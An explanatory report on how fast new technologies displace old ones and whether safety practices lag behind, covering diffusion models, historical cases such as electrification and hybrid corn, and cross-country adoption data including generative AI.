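# How fast new technologies displace old ones, and whether safety practices lag behind

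## Adoption, displacement and safety lags defined

Technological displacement happens when a new technology takes over work that an older one has been doing, as the electric motor took over from the steam engine in American factories. The change can take decades, and the older technology does not always disappear. The brakes, guards, standards and laws that reduce the harm a technology does can arrive with it, long after it, or before anyone may sell it. The speed of displacement and the timing of safety measures are now both questions about artificial intelligence, which has reached users in nearly every country since late 2022 while governments are still writing rules for it. People disagree about how fast such changes happen partly because they use the same word for different measurements.

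### General-purpose technologies

Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, gave a definition that later writers have largely kept. Such a technology is pervasive, meaning that many industries use it. It keeps improving, which lowers its users' costs, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. They attributed the pervasiveness to a generic function, an operation that many products need: continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and the electric motor, binary logic for electronics. It was hard to foresee how widely these functions would apply. Sewing and polishing did not look like jobs for a rotating shaft, and few people would have thought of mixing fuel and air in a car engine as a kind of computing.

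Diffusion can be slow in large part because of these further inventions. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with electric motors saved some energy, but much of the gain came from working out a new arrangement of the machines, which no longer had to stand near the belts and shafts of a central engine. Economists use the term co-invention for the changes that users must devise in their own products and operations to benefit from a new technology. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) observe that the literature has concentrated on how co-invention costs differ between firms. They argue that the distinct benefit of each technology also matters, such as power from steam or easier communication from the internet. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg point out that innovation by a technology's makers raises the value of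 innovation by its users, and vice versa, yet neither side collects the full gain or can foresee what the other will do. They conclude that if the two sides deal only at arm's length through the market, both will innovate "too little, too late".

Most technologies have all three properties to some extent, as Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) point out in *General Purpose Technologies*. On their measures, electricity spread more evenly across American industries than information technology had by the early 2000s, but computers improved far more. The price of computers relative to other goods fell by a factor of 10,000, compared with a factor of 10 for electricity and for motor vehicles. There is no set threshold, so whether generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) counts as a general-purpose technology is a judgement, and the answer does not determine how fast it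 will spread. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds the evidence suggestive that it does count, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reached a similar view in 2025 from early data.

### From invention to diffusion

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the economy over decades, distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. People run these together when they say that a technology "arrived". Invention produces a new method, and innovation, in the essay's sense, turns the method into a product that people can use. Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or country to start using the technology, and diffusion is its spread through a whole population of possible users, often along an S-shaped curve. Narayanan's slides on the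 same argument, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as the invention, an AI code editor as the product, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption.

The steps can take very different lengths of time. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, reprints International Energy Agency figures on several energy technologies. Solar panels took 29 years to get from prototype to market and another 25 to reach 1 percent of the market in Germany, the first country where they did so. Direct reduced iron, a way of making iron without a blast furnace, took 62 years to get to market and then eight to reach 1 percent in the United States. The iron process was therefore slower than solar panels when measured from the prototype, at 70 years against 54, but about three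 times as fast when measured from market introduction.

Products also change as they spread. WIPO gives the example of a digital inventory system built for large supermarket chains, which may need major changes before corner shops can afford it. Some late adopters who seem hesitant may be waiting for a version that suits them.

### Why one technology has several speeds

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. WIPO puts the telegraph's average lag at almost 50 years, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. A handful of users is enough to end the lag. Intensity of use, meaning how much people use a technology once it has arrived, is measured separately and can stay low for decades.

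How long electricity took to spread in the United States depends on the starting date. The country's first large central power station opened in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electric era in 1894, when by their estimate electricity supplied 1 percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, ranked by electric share. Nearly 70 percent of households had a connection by 1929, 47 years after the power station opened and 35 years after the 1 percent mark. In factories, according to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, electric motors went from under 5 percent of installed horsepower around 1900 to over 80 percent by 1930. Jovanovic and Rousseau put the share in the median industry at a little under 70 percent in 1929. These figures can both be right, because the first covers all horsepower in manufacturing and the second covers only the median industry, whatever its size.

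"Half of households" and "half of output" differ for a similar reason. A household count treats a home with a single electric lamp the same as one full of appliances, while an output measure gives more weight to larger producers. If one factory in ten makes half of an industry's goods, and only that factory switches to a new technology, half of output has switched but nine-tenths of factories have not. The order reverses when many people try a technology but few rely on it. Half of potential users may then adopt it long before it is used for half of the work.

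Generative AI so far looks like the second case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used it by August 2024, though that use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Baily and colleagues report Gallup's finding that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025 and 13 percent used it daily.

Adoption figures also depend on who is surveyed. The US Census Bureau put the share of American firms using AI at roughly 17 percent in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025. Baily and colleagues trace much of the gap to the samples. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, few of them large corporations. McKinsey uses a convenience sample, drawn from whoever was easy to reach, in which large corporations are heavily represented. Neither number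 is wrong, but reading the two as a trend would suggest a change in adoption that never happened.

### Share displacement, absolute displacement and layering

The incumbent is the technology already doing the job when a new one arrives. An incumbent might supply a whole market of 100 units a year. If the market then grows to 250 units a year and a newcomer takes half of it, the incumbent's share falls from 100 percent to 50 percent, even though its sales rise from 100 units to 125.

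The fall in the incumbent's share is share displacement. Absolute displacement is a fall in the total amount of the incumbent in use, which has not occurred here. The example shows layering, in which the new technology grows while total use of the incumbent holds steady or rises. The incumbent's total is its share multiplied by the size of the market, so an incumbent that loses half its share shrinks only if the market less than doubles. In the example, the incumbent's total would be unchanged at a market size of 200 units. If the market had stayed at 100, the same loss of share would have cut the incumbent to 50, and both kinds of displacement would have occurred.

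A chart of shares therefore cannot establish absolute displacement by itself. Jovanovic and Rousseau's chart of factory power between 1869 and 1954 shows steam's percentage of total horsepower rising, then falling as electricity replaced it. Determining whether and when the amount of steam power also fell requires a second series, measured in horsepower. World energy use is the best-known case in which shares and absolute amounts show different trends. Newell (2018) put the two charts side by side in a set of slides, calling the shares a "transition" story and the absolute growth an "addition" story. Resources for the Future's *The New Climate Math* (2018) holds that new fuels have added to old ones for more than 200 years, though how to interpret that record is disputed.

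A newcomer may have made a difference even when the result is layering. Without it, the incumbent might have grown to 250 units, or the market might have stayed near 100 because the newcomer's low price drew in the extra buyers. The totals fit both possibilities, so choosing between them requires an estimate of what would have happened without the newcomer. For safety, though, the total in use is often what matters. If there are as many old machines as ever, they most likely cause as many injuries as before, and the new machines add their own hazards.

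### Safety that comes late, and safety that comes first

A safety practice is a device, procedure, standard or law meant to reduce the harm a technology does. When it lags behind the technology, the delay has up to three parts. The recognition lag runs from the first wide use of the technology until people generally accept that a hazard exists. The remedy lag runs from then until there is a workable remedy. The uptake lag runs from then until the remedy is compulsory or in general use. These are working definitions, not standard terms in the field.

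An imaginary machine comes into wide use in 1900. By 1920 owners, doctors and officials generally accept that it maims people. In 1925 an engineer produces a guard at an affordable price, and in 1940 the law requires it. The recognition lag is 20 years, the remedy lag five and the uptake lag 15. The 40-year total doesn't show how long each stage took, which affects what people could have done to shorten the delay. If nearly all of it had been uptake lag, more research into the hazard would not have prevented any injuries.

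All of these dates are less firm than the opening date of a power station. "General acceptance" is a historian's judgement, and experts may accept a hazard decades before the public or the courts do. The end point is also hard to define, because a law that requires guards on new machines leaves the old ones unchanged. Safety practices spread gradually, as technologies do, so measuring to the first rule in any country gives a different speed from measuring to the point when half of all machines have guards. The stages can also overlap or occur in a different order, as when a remedy made for another purpose exists before anyone has noticed the hazard.

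People can miss a hazard even when they look for it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that someone had already spotted the illness.

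But safety work can also come before adoption. According to WIPO, genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, and farmers may not legally plant them until then. Safety review accounts for only part of that time, since breeders also have to adapt the plants to local soils, climates and pests. On AI, the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay claims that safety already holds back deployment wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Its evidence is a list of about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores. Most use simple statistical models that are decades old, and none use the newer methods behind chatbots. Safety is plausibly a major reason, as the essay claims, but the list doesn't show whether the cause was safety, habit, or old models that were good enough. The essay itself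 calls for more empirical work on the reasons for the lag.

Safety rules may even speed up diffusion. WIPO's examples are aircraft certification, vehicle inspection and drug approval, which give buyers a reason to trust an unfamiliar product.

Safety lags have to be tested for case by case, and the choice of cases can easily bias the result by accident. A list of famous disasters will show safety practices arriving late nearly every time, because cases where they arrived late are the ones that make the list. Technologies that regulators delayed until they were safe, or blocked permanently, cause few disasters and seldom appear on it. A fair test needs the date of wide use and the date of the safety practice for a set of cases selected without regard to the harm they caused.

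### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on displacement includes mathematical models of how a new technology takes over a market. These models define words like "fast" precisely, but they can fit past data closely without explaining why adoption sped up or slowed down when it did. Records of first use and intensity of use across many countries and two centuries are better for seeing whether the pace has changed, but they contain little about individual factories or farms. Case histories of motors, tractors, locomotives and ships explain why displacement happened as it did, but they cover only a handful of technologies, which may not be typical. Energy statistics distinguish share displacement from layering unusually well because they record totals as well as percentages. For AI, the evidence is mainly surveys, whose results depend on the sample and the wording, and forecasts, which nobody can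 check until the forecast date has passed.

The evidence on safety is thinner. Case histories can provide dates for a hazard, a remedy and a rule, but the way the cases were picked may bias the results. Counts of how much of the equipment in use has a given protection directly measure the last part of the uptake lag, but only some devices have been counted. The dates of AI policies, incidents and laws can be compared with the dates when companies released their systems. This can show which came first, but AI has been in mass use only since late 2022, so the comparison cannot yet reveal a lag as long as older technologies may have had.

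## Models of how a new technology takes over from an old one

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near their final level, so a chart of their share over time is S-shaped. Economists and engineers have proposed several possible explanations for this curve. Users may copy one another, gain different amounts from switching, wait for old equipment to wear out, or need to make other investments before the new technology is worthwhile. Each explanation suggests a different way to speed up a takeover. Analysts can also use the curve's equation to work out when use of the old technology starts to shrink and when it only loses share.

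### Imitation among users

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, tested a simple model against data on how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve innovations. As David (2003) explains in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, the reasoning behind the model is that firms hold back because they know too little about the innovation, and that they learn about it through chance contact with firms that already use it, much as people catch an infection.

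If 10 firms out of 100 use a new machine and firms meet at random, the chance that a given meeting brings a user together with a non-user is proportional to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With 50 users the figure is 0.25, and with 90 users it is back to 0.09, because hardly anyone is left to persuade. Adoption is therefore fastest at the halfway point. If s is the share of firms that have adopted and s' is the yearly rate at which that share rises, then

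s' = k s (1 − s).

The constant k is larger when firms meet more often or when a newly informed firm is more likely to adopt. The solution to this equation is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped.

Mansfield's equation can't explain how adoption begins, because if s starts at zero it stays there. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a model of first purchases of consumer durables in 1969 that avoids this problem. His equation is s' = (p + q s)(1 − s), where p stands for influences from outside the group, such as advertising, and q for imitation of people who already own the product. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, people buy at a rate of about 1 percent a year at the start. Once half of them own the product, the other half buy at a rate of 21 percent a year. Setting p to zero gives Mansfield's logistic, with q in place of k. Setting q to zero removes the S shape, and adoption is fastest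 at the start.

### Takeover time

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, reported that a simple model fitted very well in a wide variety of cases where one technology replaced another. The model uses the same logistic equation, but s is now the new technology's share of the market and 1 − s is the old one's.

In this equation, the ratio of the two shares, s/(1 − s), grows at the constant rate k. The ratio is 1/9 when the newcomer has 10 percent of the market and 9 when it has 90 percent, so it grows 81-fold between those points. The takeover time, meaning the years from 10 to 90 percent, is therefore ln 81 / k, or about 4.4 / k, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 44 years if k is 0.1 and about 88 years if k is 0.05.

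Takeover time leaves out the early period of adoption, which can be long. With k at 0.1, a new technology needs about 24 years to go from 1 percent to 10 percent, so it may be on sale for a generation before the measured period begins.

### When the incumbent starts to shrink

The logistic equation describes share displacement. Calculating absolute displacement also requires the growth rate of total demand, g. The arithmetic below is the report's own, and its growth rates are illustrative.

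The incumbent's output is total demand multiplied by its share, 1 − s. That share falls by k s (1 − s) a year, which is a fraction k s of its remaining share. The incumbent's output therefore grows at the rate g − k s, so it rises until s reaches g/k and then falls. If g is at least k, the incumbent's output never falls, even as its share goes to zero.

If demand grows 2 percent a year and k is 0.1, the threshold is 0.02/0.1, or 20 percent. If demand grows 3 percent a year and k is 0.05, the threshold is 60 percent. The table shows both cases, starting in the year the newcomer reaches 10 percent of the market.

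| | g = 2%, k = 0.1 | g = 3%, k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 44 years | 88 years |
| Newcomer's share when the incumbent peaks | 20% | 60% |
| Years until the incumbent peaks | 8 | 52 |
| Incumbent's output at its peak (start = 1) | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Years until the incumbent is back to its starting output | 15 | 114 |

In the slower case, the old technology's output more than doubles while its market share falls from 90 percent to 40 percent. Output falls back to its starting level only after 114 years, when the new technology has 97 percent of the market.

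This calculation assumes that g and k are fixed and unrelated, which is its main weakness. A cheap newcomer may attract new buyers, which raises both g and the threshold. In a recession, g can turn negative, and the incumbent then shrinks whatever the newcomer does.

### Differences in what adopters gain

Nothing so far explains why k differs between cases. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, studied this question in American farming. Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing specially bred parent lines, and when and how fast farmers adopted it varied widely across the country. He fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each state and in smaller districts, and summarised each curve by its starting date, its slope (k in the equations above) and its ceiling, the share of corn land that would eventually grow hybrids.

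Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used profit to explain when hybrid corn arrived in each region, how fast it spread, and how much of the corn land it eventually covered. Breeders had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10 percent of their corn land by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Much of the South's delay therefore came from a lack of good seed rather than from farmers' resistance to change.

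Once good seed was available, the slope, or speed of adoption, depended on how much a farmer stood to gain. Hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, but a 15 percent gain added 7.5 bushels an acre where the usual yield was 50 bushels and only 3 where it was 20. Adoption was faster where yields were high and farms grew more corn. A slope of 1.00 meant that a district took four years to go from 12 to 88 percent, and a slope of 0.5 meant eight. Even keen farmers usually planted only part of their corn land with hybrids the first time. Ceilings also varied by region. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100 percent, whereas the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at about 30 to 60 percent because hybrids did not pay on much of their land.

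Griliches also cited Mansfield's finding that differences in how quickly industrial innovations such as diesel locomotives and mining machines spread depended mostly on relative profit and the size of the initial investment. There is therefore decent evidence from two sectors that profit affects the speed of adoption, but it is less clear that profit alone determines it. Rural sociologists objected that farmers' contacts and existing practices also mattered, and Griliches conceded that poor corn land and poor farmers tended to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

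David objects that an average profit for a whole district hides large differences between farms. He proposes a threshold model instead, which he first worked out for the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper had a large fixed cost and saved labour on each acre harvested, so it paid only on farms with enough acres of grain. To use invented numbers, if a reaper costs $30 a year to own and saves 50 cents an acre, it pays on any farm with more than 60 acres of grain. If wages then rise so that it saves 75 cents an acre, the threshold drops to 40 acres, and the farms between 40 and 60 acres buy one, even though every farmer may have known about the reaper from the beginning.

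This process produces the same logistic curve as imitation if farm sizes follow a particular bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) and the threshold falls by a constant percentage each year. The slope k is then the rate at which the threshold falls, multiplied by a number that is larger when farms are more alike in size. David points out that a slope produced this way doesn't measure the innovation's relative profitability. The cause of the curve also matters in practice, because demonstration farms would speed up adoption if ignorance were holding farmers back, but would do little for a farmer whose land was too small for the machine to pay.

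Some buyers wait even when a machine would already be profitable, because they expect it to get cheaper. In a model David built with Trond Olsen, a firm should buy once the machine's yearly benefit equals the interest on its price plus the yearly fall in that price. For a machine that costs $100,000, with interest at 5 percent and a price falling by $10,000 a year, waiting a year saves $15,000. A firm that would gain $12,000 a year from the machine does better to wait, though it would buy at once if the price were steady. The price falls in this model because manufacturers learn from making more machines, so buyers who wait slow the price decline they are waiting for.

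### Complementary investment

A farmer with enough land and full information might still have had good reason to refuse hybrid corn. The plants took up more nutrients, so they needed chemical fertiliser and tanks to hold it. They also needed more water, which could mean digging a well, and the richer soil brought more weeds. A family needed cash or credit to buy new seed if a harvest failed. David calls farmers who weighed all this and declined "rational non-adopters", for whom the seed's price and yield were a small part of the decision.

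For general-purpose technologies, the missing investments may be inventions that nobody has made yet. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's argument about makers and users explains how this can delay a takeover. Suppose a better motor would cost its maker $60 million to develop and would be worth $100 million to the factories that use it, but the maker could collect only $50 million by selling it. The maker will not develop it, even though its total value exceeds its cost. Factory owners who expect no better motor then have less reason to redesign their buildings around motors, which in turn reduces the demand for better motors.

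Improvement and adoption can also reinforce each other. Factory electrification is the usual example. A modest improvement in electric motors makes it worthwhile to redesign some factories, the redesigns enlarge the market for motors, and the added sales fund further improvement. Adoption should therefore grow slowly for a long time and then rapidly, much like the lower half of a logistic curve.

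Complementary investment affects how heavily firms use a new technology, as well as whether they adopt it. A firm can buy the technology, and count as an adopter, years before it makes the changes needed to use it for most of its work.

### Stock turnover

Old equipment stays in use after people have stopped buying it. In a fleet of 1,000 machines that each last exactly 20 years, with ages spread evenly, 50 wear out every year. If the new kind makes up 100 percent of sales from today, 950 old machines are left after one year and 500 after ten. The old machines fall to a tenth of the fleet after 18 years and disappear after 20.

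Real machines do not all fail at the same age. If owners scrap 5 percent of the surviving old machines each year, the average life is about 20 years, but 60 percent of the machines are still in use after ten years, 36 percent after 20, and a tenth after about 45.

Sales seldom switch overnight either. If sales follow a logistic curve in the fleet where every machine lasts exactly 20 years, the new technology reaches half of the fleet ten years after it reaches half of sales. Statements about when a technology takes over therefore have to specify whether they refer to sales or to equipment in use.

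Owners can shorten the wait by scrapping machines early, but they normally have reason to only when running the old machine costs more than buying and running a new one. The old machine's purchase price is already spent, so the new one has to be much better. Economists have used this reasoning to build models in which each generation of equipment has a best age for replacement. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) contrasts these models, in which history has no lasting effect, with research on S-curves, which focuses on how change unfolds over time.

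### Whether incumbents improve under competition

The calculations above mostly hold the old technology fixed, but its makers can improve it. If they do, the gain from switching shrinks and the takeover slows. The "sailing ship effect" is the stronger claim that firms innovate faster in an old technology because a new one threatens it. *The legend about sailing ship effects* (Sick, Nienaber and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to a 1935 history of ships by S. C. Gilfillan and to later work by the economist Nathan Rosenberg.

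Ordinary progress is easily mistaken for this effect. Sailing ships improved during the nineteenth century while steamships were spreading, but they might have improved just as much without any steamships. *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (Howells, 2002) re-examined two supposed model cases, found the effect in neither, and concluded that it is probably rare if it happens at all. *The "sailing ship effect"* (Mendonça, 2013) returned to the case of sailing ships and found that merchant sailing ships were modernised before steam became an effective competitor, which is too early for a reaction to steam.

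Damásio and Mendonça (2018), in *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics*, tested whether sail and steam influenced each other, using yearly growth in the average tonnage of British sailing ships and steamships from 1814 to 1865. A standard linear test found no influence in either direction. They then sorted each year's growth into five speeds, from very slow to very fast, and used a method that can detect less regular relationships. This time, past changes in sail helped predict changes in steam, but not the reverse. The result counts against the idea that steam spurred improvements in sail, but only for those years. The data end around the time steam became a clear substitute for sail, so they would miss any later reaction, and average tonnage is a crude measure of how good a ship is.

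*Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023) reports the opposite result. Its new statistical analysis of the roughly 60-year contest between sail and steam confirmed the effect. For cars, Sick and colleagues found a temporary sailing ship effect in patents on conventional and newer propulsion systems. They argue that sticking with the combustion engine can be rational for a carmaker that already has the factories, suppliers and service networks for it. But emissions rules were also pushing carmakers to improve their engines, so a rise in engine patents does not by itself show that the threat of electric cars was the cause. Forecasts should probably allow for improvement in the old technology, but the evidence is too divided to assume that competition from the new one will cause it.

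### Objections to S-curves

A close logistic fit to a completed takeover is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Imitation and falling thresholds both produce a logistic curve, and David describes a third mechanism in which no firm needs to switch methods. If firms using the new method have lower costs, earn more and reinvest their earnings, their capacity grows faster than other firms', and the new method's share of output follows a logistic curve. Griliches later wrote that time in his own logistic was "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve rises as years pass but doesn't explain why.

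The measured slope also depends on which regions the analyst groups together. David notes that a single curve for all American corn would be far more drawn out than the curves for individual states, because the states started at different dates. If two regions of equal size each take four years to go from 10 to 90 percent, but one starts 12 years after the other, their combined adoption takes more than 14 years to cover the same range. A slow national curve may therefore come from late starts in some places, even if adoption is fast everywhere once it begins.

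Forecasting energy use tested the model harder than fitting past data did. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* held that the model seemed to have "great predictive power" because it had fit past data well and political and economic upheavals had not affected its curves. Nakicenovic (1985), in *Patterns of Change*, had to extend the Fisher-Pry model because more than two fuels compete at once. In his version, each fuel's share grows logistically, levels off and then declines logistically, and the one fuel that is levelling off gets whatever share the others leave. He projected that natural gas would be the dominant American energy source by the end of the century. According to Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, the regular pattern of substitution had held since the mid-nineteenth century but gave way in the mid-1980s to fairly constant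 contributions from oil, gas, coal, nuclear power and hydropower. Nakicenovic had noted that fuels sometimes strayed from their curves for over two decades before coming back, so a forecaster could wait 20 years before learning that the model had failed.

The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early data. Two technologies might each start with 1 percent of their market and an initial k of 0.2, but one has a ceiling of 100 percent and the other a ceiling of 30 percent. After ten years the first has 6.9 percent and the second 6.1 percent, a gap that ordinary survey error could hide. After 30 years they have 80 percent and 28 percent. The ceiling can also change. Griliches expected the ceilings for hybrid corn to change as breeders produced better hybrids, and in Nakicenovic's energy data each new source peaked well short of the full market because another new source arrived first.

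Collections of S-curves also consist mostly of successes, because few people keep long records of products that nobody uses any more. Fisher and Pry assumed, as Nakicenovic puts it, that a substitution which has progressed "as far as a few percent" will go on to completion. If ten technologies reach 3 percent of their markets and only four go on to 90 percent, the assumption will hold for every case in a study of those four. The other six are just as relevant to someone assessing a new technology with 3 percent of its market.

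## Two centuries of adoption records across countries

To test whether technologies now spread faster than they used to, researchers need records of many technologies in many countries over a long period. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn introduced such a dataset in 2004, called Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT). It includes quantities such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships, the number of telephones and the amount of steel made by a particular process. In their 2010 paper *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, they used it to estimate when 15 technologies reached 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

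### Dating adoption from the shape of a curve

These adoption dates are estimates, and they do not come from archives that mention a first telegraph line or a first car. A draft under the same title, Comin and Hobijn (2008), explains the method. After allowing for national income, it assumes that the logarithm of the amount of a technology in use follows the formula

a + b t + c ln(t − T),

where t is the current year and T is the year the technology arrived. The level a differs from country to country. Comin and Hobijn estimate b and c from American data, which they trust most, and apply the same values everywhere else.

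The last term reveals T, the year of arrival, because it grows by about 1/(t − T) a year. That is 0.1 ten years after arrival and 0.02 fifty years after, so growth slows sharply in a country that started recently and hardly changes in one that started long ago. For steam and motor ships, the bend in each country's curve implies arrival in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lags from an American steamboat patent of 1788 are therefore 25, 80, 113 and 171 years.

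Each date is a best fit to a country's later record, so a few ships could have been in service well before then. The model also assumes that a country stays equally far behind on every later improvement. "Adoption lag" in these studies therefore means a little more than the wait for a first use.

The method gave usable dates for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with more than ten years of data. Most of the other estimates were implausible because they put adoption more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn blame noisy data, series that start long after the technology arrived, and upheavals such as civil wars and decolonisation, which bent the curves of some African countries the wrong way. The average probably gives too much weight to countries with good records, which may well have been early adopters.

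The draft's average adoption lag was 47 years, slightly above the published figure, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18 percent. Newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries. If that is right, the speed-up began long before the internet or the growth of world trade after 1945.

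### Earlier arrival and a wider gap in use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated adoption lags and intensity of use separately, using data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. When they plotted the use of a technology relative to national income, the countries' curves had similar shapes but different positions. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country used less of it at every stage.

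An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), shows Indonesia's curve for steam and motor ships 131 years behind Britain's, and Vietnam's curve for personal computers only 11 years behind America's. But the vertical gap between the curves was larger for computers, at about fivefold, compared with two and a half times for ships.

The whole dataset showed the same pattern. The average adoption lag was 42 years, and it shortened more in poor countries than in rich ones, but intensity of use diverged. Non-Western countries used technologies 47 percent as intensively as Western ones on average, and the gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. When Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth, the income gap between Western and non-Western countries widened 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in reality. In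 the model, the late arrival of technologies accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use for the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why intensity diverged. They did adjust for the fact that richer countries can afford more of any technology. Their basic adjustment assumes that demand rises in proportion to income, but they report similar results without that assumption.

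*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, had found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year. This is compatible with the previous result because it follows a single technology over time, while the previous result compares older technologies with newer ones. Poor countries can be catching up on both telephones and computers and still end up further behind on computers than on telephones.

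### WIPO's extension to newer technologies

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a background paper for WIPO's 2026 report, added solar power, wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, bringing the total to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years. The method gave usable estimates for 57 percent of the 2,233 combinations of country and technology.

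WIPO reports average lags of almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car and under 20 for the mobile phone. The background paper's table gives 51, 39 and 14 years, respectively. WIPO's chart also shows a lag close to zero for generative AI, but that point did not come from the same method, because WIPO left generative AI out of the estimates as too recent.

The background paper's abstract reports that lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The 15-year figure does not match the results table, where only two of the 31 technologies date from after 2000, with average lags of seven years for 3G and two for 4G. Weighting each technology by its number of countries gives an average lag of about 55 years for those invented before 1950 and about 17 years for those invented from 1950 on. The abstract's 15 years looks more like a figure for the whole period since 1950.

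The fall in adoption lags is large on either reading, but it did not happen for every technology. The lags for solar power (56 years), electric cars (37) and wind power (23) average about 39 years, the same as the lag for the original motor car, which the paper dates from 1885.

Fink and colleagues confirm that the gap in intensity of use between developing and advanced economies was wider for newer technologies than for older ones, but only among technologies invented before 1990. Their headline figure is that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, but that average seems to include the advanced economies, and elsewhere they give 44 percent. The gap closes or reverses for mobile networks, where they put developing economies at 110 percent of the advanced level for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G.

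This reversal depends on three technologies and a weak measure of use. The data include everyone who lives within range of a network, even people who do not own a phone. The method also adjusts for income, so a poor country with the same coverage as a rich one can score above 100 percent. The same table implies a level of only about 43 percent for mobile phones themselves and for the internet. Wind power is better evidence of convergence because it is measured by electricity generated, and developing economies are almost level with advanced ones. However, only 32 countries had usable estimates for it.

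### Household goods, energy and crops

Researchers can use data on household goods to measure how fast products spread without needing an invention date. Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), which WIPO summarises, covered 31 electrical goods that went on sale to American households between 1923 and 1996. In the mid-twentieth century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved, and microwave ovens and personal computers spread twice as fast as washing machines and refrigerators had.

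He attributed the change to several causes, including higher incomes, low unemployment and changes in the make-up of households. Some products also needed little new infrastructure, or infrastructure that companies could build quickly, such as broadcasting for radios and televisions. Because part of the speed-up came from buyers and their surroundings, a product that arrived in a recession or needed a new network might not spread as quickly.

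Energy technologies do not show a steady trend. WIPO reproduces International Energy Agency figures for six of them, including the solar panels and the iron process described earlier. The figures cover each technology only until it reaches 1 percent of the market in the first country to get that far.

| Technology and country | Prototype | Years to market | Years from market to 1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
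| Direct reduced iron, United States | 1909 | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Solar panels, Germany | 1954 | 29 | 25 | 54 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Lithium-ion car batteries, Norway | 1979 | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| LED lights, United Kingdom | 1992 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The oldest technology was the slowest to reach 1 percent and the newest, LED lights, was the fastest, but the speeds of the four in between did not follow their age. Nuclear power, with a prototype from 1941, was faster than everything except LED lights. Six cases are too few to establish a trend, and these are best cases, because every other country took longer to reach 1 percent.

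Genetically modified crops spread faster in some countries than in others. Modified soybeans took two years to go from the first recorded planting to 80 percent of soybean land in Bolivia, three in Argentina, seven in the United States and 20 in Canada. Cotton took ten years in the United States and five in South Africa, which WIPO attributes partly to South Africa's streamlined approvals. But maize took 13 years in South Africa and 12 in the United States, so approval rules cannot fully explain the differences. Pakistan's figure for cotton is one year, mainly because its farmers were growing the modified plants informally before the official start.

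### Whether diffusion is speeding up

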